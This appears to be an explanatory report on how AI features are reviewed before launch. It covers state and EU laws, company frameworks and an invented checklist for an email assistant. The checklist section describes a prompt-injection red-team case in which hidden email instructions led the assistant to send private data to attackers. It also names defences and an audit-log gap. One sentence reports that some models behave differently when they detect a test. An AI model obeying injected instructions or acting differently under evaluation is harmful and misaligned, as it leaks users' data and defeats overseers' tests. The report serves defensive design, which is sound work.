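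California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. When a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions by the day of release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. These larger developers must also publish a frontier safety framework and follow it.

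SB 53 does not require companies to get permission before a launch. A company could report a worrying test result, explain why it considers the risk acceptable and release the model the same day. The legal pressure comes from the company's own published framework, which it must follow by law. The weakness of this approach is that it encourages companies to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

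Two similar state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It was the first state law to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 briefing, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could check whether a company followed its release procedure, which readers cannot tell from a published framework.

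All three state laws are aimed at companies that develop frontier models, not at companies that only build features on those models, however many people use their products.

### Rules that apply to features

The broadest feature-level rule on any large technology company predates generative AI. It comes from a privacy case against Facebook, now Meta, that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled in 2019. The resulting order took effect in 2020 and lasts twenty years. Meta must conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice, including those of Instagram and WhatsApp, before introducing it, and must document its decisions. If a change poses a material privacy risk, staff must write a statement covering what data it uses, what Meta will tell users about this, and which safeguards will limit the risk.

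An AI feature needs this review because it is a new product or a change to one, regardless of who trained the model or how capable it is. Under the order, an independent assessor examines the privacy programme every two years, and the FTC can request the quarterly reports that Meta's compliance officers prepare for its chief executive. In 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta from launching anything new until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps. Meta contested the proposal.

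The order binds only Meta and covers only privacy. A chatbot that handles personal data correctly but gives a teenager dangerous advice could pass the review it requires. Still, the order has required Meta to check every feature since 2020, which undermines the argument that there are too many features for any regulator to require this.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The operator of the service must comply with the law, whether or not it trained the model.

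One of these duties is a launch requirement. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to crisis services. It must also publish the details. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must give reminders at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Users injured by a violation can sue the operator.

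The definition of a companion chatbot depends on what the chatbot can do, so a company cannot avoid the law just by calling its product something else. A general assistant with a long memory might qualify even if its team never thought of it as a companion. The protections for minors are easier to avoid because they depend on the operator knowing a user's age.

In the EU, the main rules for ordinary features are the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act, which apply regardless of model size. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on the text, sound, images and video their systems generate. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* also says that deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must tell people about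 deepfakes and some AI-written publications on matters of public interest.

Most of these duties began on 2 August 2026. The EU gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems released on or after 2 August had to mark their output from launch. The extension for older systems has now ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

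The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) were approved in draft on 20 July, thirteen days before the duties began, so product teams had little time to absorb them. The Commission said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were finished.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers apps designed for this purpose. It also covers general image editors if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

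The European Union lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, filtering prompts and outputs, and giving people a way to report abuse. A provider must also respond when users find a way around these safeguards. This resembles an ordinary launch requirement because the team has to think about likely misuse, test its defences and prepare for reports after release. The regulation's ban on abuse material is not meant to prevent legitimate red teaming where national law permits it.

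The AI Act's heaviest duties for applications apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and take effect on 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

### The gap between models and features

Suppose a developer releases a frontier model in January, after red teaming it and publishing the reports its commitments require. In March, another company connects the model to its customers' mailboxes and lets it send messages. The model has not changed, so neither the White House commitments nor SB 53 requires a new test or report. Yet an attacker can now use prompt injection to steal private documents, which was impossible before the model had access to the mailboxes.

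The European transparency duties apply to the assistant, but they would do little to stop this attack. Users would know they were dealing with AI, and its messages would carry a machine-readable mark, but the attacker would still get the documents. General laws on privacy, security and consumer protection would matter more. They can punish a company for poor security, but they seldom specify which tests an AI feature must pass before launch.

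There is a good case for applying the frontier commitments to models. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can probably do so through many products, and its developer is best placed to detect this ability. One careful test can then cover every product that uses the model. Repeating the test for each product would be wasteful, and most of the companies that make those products would lack the necessary experts.

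The same reasoning doesn't hold for risks that depend on who uses a feature and what it can access, because the product team decides these things later. The frontier commitments are therefore reasonable for the dangers they were written for, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular feature is ready to launch.

### How duties pass along the supply chain

When two companies contribute to a feature, the law usually divides the duties between them. Copilot Cowork, for example, ran on Anthropic's models at its general release. Under the AI Act, Anthropic must document its models and give Microsoft the information it needs to build on them. Microsoft provides the application, so it must make sure that users know they are dealing with AI and that the output carries the required marks. Microsoft remains responsible for this even if Anthropic supplies some of the technology.

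A feature developer can also take on a model provider's duties if it changes the model enough. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest a threshold, which is met when the change uses one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Few product teams come near that. Writing instructions for a model, connecting it to a calendar or training it lightly on company documents would normally leave the provider's duties with the original developer.

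For high-risk systems, the EU also requires a written agreement between the company that builds the system and the supplier of its model, specifying what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. If a company turns someone else's ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share its documentation, explain known failures and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will probably put such a statement in their standard terms, which would leave the second company to find another supplier or do without the help.

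Ordinary features have no equivalent rule on contracts, so a product team depends on the model's public documentation and whatever its company has negotiated. A large buyer such as Microsoft can probably get answers from a model developer, but a small company that pays for the same model by credit card may not. The developer also needs information from the feature team, which is often the first to see how the model fails in real use, but the frontier commitments place no general duty on that team to share it.

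Who supervises a feature in Europe also depends on who developed its model. Under the amended Act, the AI Office is generally the sole supervisor of an application when the same corporate group developed both the application and its general-purpose model. National authorities generally supervise an application built on another company's model, unless it is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Two similar assistants could therefore have different regulators, and a company that switches model suppliers might change regulators even if users see no difference.

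### How companies turn these duties into internal rules

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet several legal duties with one set of procedures. It is the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. According to OpenAI (2026), the older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how the company manages the most serious risks, including in ways the law does not require.

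OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its four risk categories are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each category except manipulation. In the cyber category, a model in the lowest tier offers help comparable to public resources, while one in the highest tier might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

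To meet the legal duty to assess a model, staff first run automated tests, with thresholds set in advance for scores that suggest the model may have reached a new tier. Some of these tests can rule out a tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so the company also considers red teaming and expert opinion. If the remaining risk is too great, the company does not deploy the model without more safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff record why, along with any foreseeable changes that could make that judgement wrong, so that later teams have something specific to watch for.

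OpenAI records the results in a single type of document, which serves as the Model Report in Europe and the transparency report in California. Its legal staff oversee changes to the framework, and its Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance with the EU code. A separate incident plan includes checking whether the company must notify an authority and by when. The framework does not name New York or Illinois. Its wording on outside experts, whose input OpenAI "may" seek, is also looser than Illinois's audit rule, so the company will probably have to add to the framework before 2028.

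The framework covers features mainly through its rules for updating a model's report. If OpenAI has good reason to think that its case for a model's safety no longer holds, it will reassess the risk and update the report as appropriate. One example the framework gives is an integration into OpenAI's own systems that materially increases the risk. Launching a powerful new agent could therefore lead OpenAI to reassess whether the underlying model is safe. However, this applies only to models covered by the EU Act, and someone first has to notice that the feature has changed the risk. The example also leaves out products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

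This approach has limits when the risk is manipulation. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation yet and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. That may be right, since a system's power to manipulate people depends partly on its memory, personality and audience. A product-level launch review would be the natural place to examine these product features, but the framework does not provide one.

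Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard applies to individual features, so the company can turn a general promise into work for a product team. In its 2025 answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire, Microsoft said that product teams generally red-team their own models and applications unless these count as high risk, and that reviewers check the results in a "launch readiness assessment". The Seoul commitments require red teaming only for frontier models and systems, so Microsoft uses it much more widely than it promised there.

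Microsoft requires teams to build in a way for users to report concerns and to have a repeatable process for handling them, which fits the Hiroshima code's call to watch for problems after release. By 2025, its Bing image generator was attaching a record of origin to every picture, more than a year before the EU required machine-readable marks. For the most capable models, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework sets a procedure for applying the Seoul threshold. Models with a high or critical risk of helping with weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous work go to further review, and Microsoft promises to pause if it cannot reduce the risk enough.

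A company's internal standard can fill much of the gap between the requirements for models and those for features, but the company can rewrite that standard. If Microsoft stopped requiring red teaming for its ordinary features, it would probably not break any of the frontier commitments or state laws. The duties marked "None" in the table have no direct counterpart when a feature launches, so any equivalent check depends on the company's own rules.

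| Outside duty | Launch requirement it can become | Counterpart for features |
|---|---|---|
| White House: red-team and report on new frontier models | Outside testing and a public report before a model's release | **None** |
| Seoul: set risk thresholds and do not deploy above them | A decision on severe risks before a model's release | **None**, unless the feature is itself a frontier system |
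| Hiroshima: test advanced systems and report on significant releases | Tests before deployment and public documentation | Partial, because some applications may qualify |
| Paris Call: disclose known risks and be able to shut models down | A tested way to stop the model | **None** |
| EU AI Act and code: assess and document general-purpose models | A written decision that the risk is acceptable, and a report to the AI Office | **None**, though feature teams must receive information about the model |
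| SB 53: publish a transparency report and follow a published framework | A report by the day of the model's release | **None** |
| RAISE Act and SB 315: publish a framework; in Illinois, undergo audits | An incident process and records that an auditor can check | **None** |
| EU transparency rules: disclose AI and mark its output | A notice to users and machine-readable marks | Yes |
| EU ban on abusive sexual images | Tested safeguards and a way to handle reports of misuse | Yes, for features that generate or alter such material |
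| FTC order: review new and modified products for privacy | A documented privacy review before launch | Yes, at Meta only |
| SB 243: protect users of companion chatbots | A published self-harm protocol, an AI notice and reminders for minors | Yes, for companion chatbots |

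## A common launch checklist applied to one feature

No large technology company has published its full internal launch checklist. The checklist below is reconstructed from companies' published rules and the legal duties that apply to AI features, and no company has said it uses this exact checklist.

The most detailed public source is the second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022), which the company has since replaced. It set out requirements item by item, including who had to review the evidence and when a team had to return to it, so it still shows how a principle becomes a task for a product team. The standard set no numerical pass levels. Each team had to define its own "Responsible Release Criteria", such as an acceptable error rate, and test against them. The numbers in the checklist are therefore invented, and a real company might choose stricter or looser ones.

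The feature, also invented, is an assistant in a consumer email service that reads the user's mailbox, drafts replies and sends them. It runs on another developer's model and works in six languages. Once all users have it, it will handle about 10 million emails a day.

### The twelve items

This assistant would get all twelve items at triage because it reads private messages and acts for the user. A tool that only corrects spelling would get fewer.

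| Item | Trigger | Evidence | Pass level | Approver | Approval lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and inventory entry | Every feature | A named owner and deputy, and an entry in the company's register of AI systems | The entry matches the product the team plans to release | Product vice president | The owner changes, or a year passes |
| Intended and barred uses | Every feature | An assessment of uses, likely misuse and the people at risk | Evidence supports every intended use, and none is on the company's banned list | Responsible AI reviewer | A new use appears, or a year passes |
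| Source and version of the model | Every feature | The supplier's documents and the exact version number | Testers used the version that users will get | Engineer from another team | The version changes |
| Data and privacy | Any personal data | A list of what the feature reads, keeps and shares, and a test on 1,000 ordinary emails | No draft reveals details from an unrelated conversation | Privacy reviewer | The use of data changes, or a year passes |
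| Security | Text from outsiders, combined with private data or the power to act | 1,000 emails with hidden instructions | No message leaves without the user's approval | Security reviewer | The model or its tools change, or six months pass |
| Harmful content | Any generated text or images | Hostile and ordinary requests, with people checking a sample of the automated grades | No help with serious crimes, and lesser failures in at most 1% of tests | Responsible AI reviewer | The model or filters change, or a year passes |
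| Accuracy across languages | Each language on offer | 1,000 graded drafts per language | Serious errors in at most 2% of drafts, and no language more than one point worse than the best | Quality reviewer | The model changes, or a year passes |
| Minors and emotionally sensitive use | Possible users under 18, or emotional subjects | Tests of age controls, and 300 messages about illness, death or self-harm | No access for minors at first, and no unsuitable draft | Child-safety and mental-health specialists | The audience changes, or a year passes |
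| Human approval of consequential actions | Sending, paying, deleting or signing | A trial in which 200 people use a nearly finished version | At least 90% notice a wrong recipient | Central reviewer for agents | The approval screen changes, or a year passes |
| Disclosure and application card | Every feature | A notice to users, machine-readable marks and a public card | All three are in place on launch day | Legal reviewer | The functions change, or a year passes |
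| Rollout, monitoring, shutdown and incident plan | Every feature | A schedule, alarm levels and a timed shutdown drill | The team can switch the feature off everywhere within 15 minutes | Reliability engineer | The next stage of the rollout |
| Changes that trigger a new review | Every feature | A list of such changes, and software that blocks any release containing them | The software blocks a trial change | Launch office | A year passes |

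The assessment of uses comes early so that a team can drop a bad idea before putting much work into it. Under Microsoft's 2022 rules, reviewers had to approve the assessment before development started. On Microsoft's form, teams list the potential benefits and harms to each group with a stake in the system. For the email assistant, one such group is the people who write to the user. They never chose to have an AI system read their messages. The team might bar uses such as rejecting job applicants or sending legal notices.

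The checklist includes the exact model version because developers update models often, and a test of one version is weak evidence about the next. Public accounts of a product can differ about the version. Petri's *Microsoft Releases Copilot Cowork to Automate Enterprise Workflows Across Microsoft 365* listed Claude Opus 4.8 among the models in Cowork at general release, while Microsoft's application card lists Opus 4.7. Both may be right for different dates, but a reviewer needs to know which version the testers used.

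Tests for harmful content have to fit the feature. Meta's *Building Generative AI Responsibly* says that in 2023 red teamers tested whether the company's new generative features would help with criminal planning, human trafficking and regulated substances, among other subjects. The email assistant needs some of the same tests, but users are more likely to misuse it to write a convincing scam or a hundred different threats to a former partner.

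Microsoft's 2022 rules had teams set the largest acceptable gap in accuracy between demographic groups, and any minimum accuracy that every group should reach. The checklist treats languages the same way, because an average across six languages could hide a bad result in the smallest one.

Emotionally sensitive use belongs on the checklist for an email tool because people learn of deaths, divorces and suicide attempts by email. A cheerful draft thanking a friend for "the update" could do harm if a busy user sent it. The assistant should recognise such messages and leave the reply to the user. If someone's life may be in danger, it should also show a crisis line number.

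Human approval needs its own test because people may press a button without reading what they are approving. Microsoft's 2022 rules required teams to check whether people could oversee a nearly finished version in realistic conditions. The rules also required teams to record how long it would take to switch a feature off on every device, but they set no maximum, so a team could comply even if the shutdown was very slow. A timed shutdown drill with a limit is stricter.

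Microsoft's old rules also required a review of the impact assessment at least once a year, when a system gained a new intended use, and before each new release stage. The checklist adds new models, tools, data and memory to these triggers, since each can change what the feature does or what an attacker can reach. Including memory has a precedent in Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, which describes how the team that added memory to Microsoft 365 Copilot had to go through a Sensitive Use review.

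### One pass, one failure and one waiver

The email assistant passed the data and privacy item. Testers ran 1,000 ordinary emails through it, each in a mailbox full of unrelated private messages, and searched the drafts for details from those messages. They found none. The privacy reviewer approved the item for a year, or until the assistant gets access to new kinds of data.

The feature failed the security item. In the original design, the assistant sent "routine" replies, such as appointment confirmations, without asking the user. Red teamers hid instructions in 1,000 emails. In 31 cases, the assistant classified its reply as routine and sent private information to the attacker.

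Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) explains the weakness of this design, using an email bot as its main example. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input from people it has no reason to trust.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

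An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The email assistant has all three, because anyone can send it a message, it reads the whole mailbox and it can write to any address. Meta also offers alternatives, such as processing mail only from trusted senders. That would stop the attack, but the assistant could then not handle a first message from a new customer.

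The team removed automatic sending. Ordinary software outside the model now holds every message until the user approves it, and the approval screen highlights any recipient who was not already in the conversation. The testers then tried another 1,000 attacks, including 400 new ones, and no message was sent without approval. This result is more trustworthy than most test scores because the software blocks unapproved messages whatever the model produces.

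In the second round, nine drafts still contained information the attacker wanted and were addressed to the attacker. The security reviewer passed the item but recorded those drafts because a hurried user might approve one. Meta likewise warns about users "blindly confirming" what is on the screen. The team also added the successful attacks to the tests it runs on every new version. Microsoft offers developers a tool, RAMPART, for turning red-team findings into repeatable tests.

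The waiver concerned Polish. The other five languages met the accuracy requirement, but 34 of the 1,000 Polish drafts, or 3.4%, contained a serious error, such as a wrong date or a refusal that read like an acceptance. The team had few Polish-speaking employees and had translated most of its test emails from English, so it did not know how well the result matched real Polish mail. It asked to start with a small group of Polish users. The reviewer agreed, and the waiver recorded:

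- The requirement, the pass level and the actual result.
- The reason for going ahead, and why the team could not simply fix the problem first.
- Who might suffer, which included the people receiving the emails.
- The temporary safeguards, namely a warning above each Polish draft and a limit of 1% of Polish-speaking users.
- The name of the executive who accepted the risk, who worked outside the product group.
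- An expiry date 60 days away, after which the software would switch Polish off unless someone renewed the waiver.
- The result that would end the waiver early, which was a serious error rate above 5% in any week.
- A place to list later incidents, so that the company could check whether its waivers were wise.

Microsoft's 2022 rules included an early form of this record. When a system missed certain release criteria, its team had to consult the reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". For sensitive uses, the team also had to consult the Office of Responsible AI. The rules did not require an expiry date, so a gap could stay open for a long time. They also required teams to tell customers about demographic groups that might get worse results. By the same logic, the email assistant's public card should mention its problem with Polish.

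A company's reviewers cannot waive checklist items that the law requires. In the EU, for example, the assistant's output must carry machine-readable marks.

### The arithmetic of 1,000 clean tests

The privacy test found no failures in 1,000 emails, but the assistant could still leak information quite often. If *p* is the true failure rate, and the trials are independent and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore near 3 in 1,000. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures.

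At 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean about 30,000 failures daily. Limiting the assistant to 1% of that use would reduce this to about 300.

These figures are upper bounds. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot distinguish a safe assistant from one that fails thousands of times a day. An assistant with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would leak 10,000 times a day at full release, yet it would still have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure.

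Larger tests help, though the numbers soon become impractical for people to check by hand.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Possible failures a day at 10 million uses | Possible failures a day at a 1% rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1 every 100 days |

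Microsoft's review of its MAI-Image-2 image generator is one of the few with a public test size. People checked more than 2,000 generated images and found what Microsoft calls "a very small number" that were potentially harmful. Even if 2,000 images had all been harmless, the upper bound on the rate of harmful images would have been about 1.5 in 1,000. That may be good enough for mild or ambiguous images, but it would be a poor basis for ruling out rare, seriously harmful ones.

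Human approval reduces harmful email leaks, because a leak in a draft does no harm until someone sends it. If users caught 90% of the bad drafts, the 30,000 possible failures would fall to 3,000, which would still send a lot of private information to the wrong people.

The right pass level depends on how bad a failure is. If 3 out of 1,000 drafts contained a clumsy sentence, almost nobody would mind and the company could release the feature to everyone, but the same rate of leaked medical records would be a good reason to stop the launch.

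### Why real tests are weaker

Test emails are seldom independent, because testers tend to write a few dozen and then vary the names, dates and wording. If 1,000 test emails come from 50 templates, and all the versions of a template succeed or fail together, the team has in effect run 50 trials. The upper bound is then about 6%, or 600,000 possible failures a day. In practice, the bound would probably fall between this figure and the one for independent tests, but adding more versions of the same emails would not lower it much.

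Tests are rarely representative either. Test mailboxes are usually new and tidy, while a real one may hold fifteen years of forwarded threads, two contacts named Anna, and a message that answers three questions. The team's own emails also come mostly from people who work in technology. Rare combinations that nobody thought to test will turn up every day among 10 million uses.

Attackers make this worse because they choose their inputs. Even if a hidden instruction works only once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker can make those attempts, find the wording that works and send it to a million people. The failure rate in earlier tests is therefore a poor predictor of how often new attacks will succeed.

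The measurements can be wrong too. Microsoft reports that its researchers found serious flaws in common red-teaming metrics, and that some models behave differently when they detect a test. If an automated grader misses half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean trials doubles to about 6 in 1,000.

Staged rollout and monitoring are on the checklist because they address some of these problems. At a 1% rollout, the email assistant would handle 100,000 emails a day from real mailboxes. In three days it would match the 300,000 trials in the table, while the company could still stop it before most users were at risk. The company should choose these early users at random, since people who volunteer for a preview are likely to be more skilled and more forgiving than other users. A random sample would still include few users of less common languages, so the team should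 count results for each language separately.

Real use counts as a test only if someone notices the failures. A user who approves a draft that leaks information probably won't report it, because they didn't notice the leak. The company shouldn't have employees read private mail to look for problems, so it has to rely on automatic checks that keep the mail private and on indirect signs, such as complaints, heavy edits to drafts and messages that users recall after sending. A first week with no reported problems is therefore weaker evidence than 700,000 trials without a failure.

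The monitoring needs testing too. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without the access appearing in the standard Microsoft 365 audit log. A separate logging system had recorded the activity, so Microsoft was able to search more than 90 million log entries, and it found no evidence of harm to customers. The email assistant's team could test its monitoring before launch by staging a few leaks in test accounts and checking whether they trigger alerts.

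### Approving actions in Cowork and Chrome

Copilot Cowork is the closest real product to the email assistant. Under Meta's rule, it needs supervision because it reads messages from outsiders, has access to private files and can send email. Its main safeguard is an approval screen that previews the message. According to its application card, a user can choose "Don't ask again" for one type of action, but the choice lasts only for the current conversation.

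Microsoft's card describes this safeguard as a pause before any sensitive action, but its case study makes an exception for permission given in the original instruction. The exception is convenient, but it brings back part of the vulnerability that the email assistant's team had to fix. Suppose a user tells Cowork to answer everyone who asks about Friday's meeting and to send the replies without checking. One of those emails could contain a hidden instruction, and Cowork would already have permission to send. Cowork is designed to flag suspected injection attempts, which should stop some of these attacks.

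Scheduled tasks raise a similar problem. Cowork can run a task every morning, perhaps while the user is asleep. It is unclear from the card whether such a task waits for approval before it sends anything. A launch reviewer should ask, because if it doesn't wait, the approval requirement fails to cover one of the product's more useful functions.

Google's agent in Chrome encounters hidden instructions on web pages, including in advertisements and customer reviews. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a layered defence. One model plans each action, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. The critic receives only a short description of the proposed action, not the page itself, so an attacker's text on the page cannot reach it directly. A critic like this would suit the email assistant well,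 because it could veto an email to a stranger when the user had asked for a summary.

Chrome also limits the sites the agent can use for a task. The full design separates sites the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type, much as the email assistant might be allowed to read a newsletter but not reply to it. Google's first release had no separate read-only list. Parker says the company needed to see how the limits affected real tasks. On the reconstructed checklist, that release would require a waiver with a deadline for finishing the full version.

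Some of Chrome's checks are more reliable than others. Before the agent opens a banking or medical site, the browser compares the address with a list and asks the user to confirm. Before the agent makes a payment or sends a message, it "will try to pause", in Parker's words. Two months later, Google described such confirmation as mandatory. Parker's wording is probably more accurate when a model has to recognise that an action is sensitive, because models sometimes get this wrong. Confirmation is easier to enforce in the email assistant, because "send" is a single command that ordinary software can block every time.

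By August 2026, Google had also given users a way to check what the agent did. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) reports that the browser history now labels pages the agent visited in the background. These labels can help a user notice a payment that should not have happened, though they cannot undo it.

### Health advice, where approval helps little

An approval button works for email because users usually know whom they meant to write to. It does little for Copilot Health, because someone who asks whether a pain is serious doesn't already know the answer and so can't check the one they get.

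The Copilot Health team therefore had to do more of the checking before release. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Clinical and safety experts helped design large automated tests, and red teamers looked for unusual cases. To keep answers close to reliable sources, the team used a published framework for judging the credibility of health information. The product also shows answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments.

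Microsoft chose US adults for the first release, in May 2026, because they matched the people in its earlier user research. This is unusually good practice, since it keeps the first users close to the group the company has evidence about. The evidence will be weaker when Microsoft offers the product to teenagers or in other countries, even though many of the clinicians worked abroad. Clinicians in another country can judge whether an answer is sound, but they are a poor substitute for frightened patients there who leave out many of their symptoms.

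The test-size problem is severe in health. Microsoft says people ask more than 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products. Copilot Health receives only some of these, but if one answer in a million were dangerous across all of them, people would receive more than 50 dangerous answers a day. A panel of 250 clinicians could not find such a rare failure by reading answers. They are better suited to finding common faults, such as a reassuring tone where the product should urge someone to see a doctor.

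### Published tests and later changes

Microsoft's card for Cowork covers many of the checklist's items. It names the models and advises against uses that need guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings and medical decisions. It also describes tests of whether Cowork picks the right recipients and whether an attacker can make it email the wrong people or get around the approval step. Users can pause or cancel a task at any time.

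The card gives no results for any of these tests. Microsoft's account of Copilot Health includes no pass level or failure rate either. Google measures how often attacks on its Chrome agent succeed and uses that rate to judge each engineering change, but Parker doesn't publish it. The companies have some reason for caution, since a detailed list of successful attacks could help other attackers. An overall failure rate, published with the number of trials, would help attackers much less and would let customers estimate how many failures to expect at their own level of use.

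One missing detail is how well Cowork works in languages other than English. Microsoft says Cowork is "optimized for English" and that its support for other languages depends partly on the underlying model. A Polish company can learn from this that it should be careful, but it can't tell whether 1% or 10% of its emails will need correction. The invented waiver for Polish would be more useful to the company because it includes a 3.4% error rate.

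Since releasing Cowork, Microsoft has added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and started promoting browser automation that can, for example, download an invoice from a supplier's website. Under the reconstructed checklist, Microsoft would need to recheck accuracy, harmful content and security for the new models, because the earlier tests used Anthropic's models. It would also need to recheck security and human approval for automation on the user's own computer, because an attacker could now hide instructions on a supplier's billing page.

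Microsoft is also still widening the audience. Its *Get started with Cowork* lists the version for work and school accounts as generally available and the version for personal accounts as a preview. Personal accounts usually have no administrator who can switch the feature off or limit it to a pilot group, so repeating the old tests would not be enough. The team would also need to find out how people use the agent without IT oversight.

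## What leaked documents and employees say about enforcement

Reviewers at these companies have launch dates to worry about, and the companies seldom publish what happens when a feature misses a requirement the week it is due to launch. Most of the public evidence comes from leaked documents, journalists' interviews with staff, and lawsuits.

Many of the insiders who describe enforcement are anonymous, often because they fear retaliation, and some left their companies after losing an argument about safety. Each usually knows only one project or team. Employees whose reviews went smoothly have little reason to call a journalist, so leaks can't show how often companies overrule reviewers. Still, insiders are often the only people who can reveal that a company overrode its own reviewers, since the company is unlikely to announce it. The most reliable facts are those the company confirms or doesn't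 dispute when it replies.

### Google's Green Lane and the launch of Bard

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 alarmed Google's leaders, who declared a "code red" the next month. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation about the "Green Lane", a fast track for AI approvals. Google also planned to let AI teams do some of their own reviews and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. The aim was to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*.

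A fast track can be reasonable. Google's launch engineers had used one for years, but only for launches that met written conditions. The Green Lane, however, was for generative AI, which Google's reviewers had much less experience with, and it is unclear what a product needed to qualify. Some staff had a fair complaint about the slower process. They felt that Google never turned its best AI into products because it feared bad publicity, for instance if a model showed bias.

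*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, examines Google's decision to release Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. It draws on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former workers. One employee who tried Bard before its launch in March 2023 called it "a pathological liar", and another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed a February message in which an employee begged colleagues not to launch it.

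Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her reviewers that products would still need 100% for child safety, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. She accepted a lower score because of the need for speed, though it is reasonable to be stricter about child safety than about milder harms. It is unclear what 80% would have meant for users.

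In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said she overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with better guardrails and disclaimers.

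These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In her statement, Gennai does not dispute that her reviewers thought Bard wasn't ready, and Google launched it anyway. Asking senior people to decide was also normal. Google wrote in an outline of its AI Principles reviews that a council of senior executives decides cases that might affect several products. In effect, the leaders gave Bard a waiver with conditions. Google has not published any record of who accepted the risk or when the waiver would expire.

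More seriously, the leaders may not have seen what the reviewers concluded. An anonymous former employee alleged that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses before passing them up, according to Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*. Settling this would require the original and final versions of the review. Gennai defended her decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that demos did not usually go through those review steps. Google called the allegations old, inaccurate and the view of one former employee.

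The same former employee said that Google assigned reviews through an online form that sent no alerts, that some reviewers lacked a technical background, and that product teams could refuse to run the tests reviewers asked for. The claim about refusals has better support, because two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for reviews at Google Cloud and reviews of sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children.

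Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, doubted that the code red had changed much. She told The Washington Post that people who warned of harms had never had any power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting". Others at Google thought its checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. These accounts describe Google in early 2023, before Pichai announced common launch requirements and before the company had its current Launch Review forum for models.

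### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

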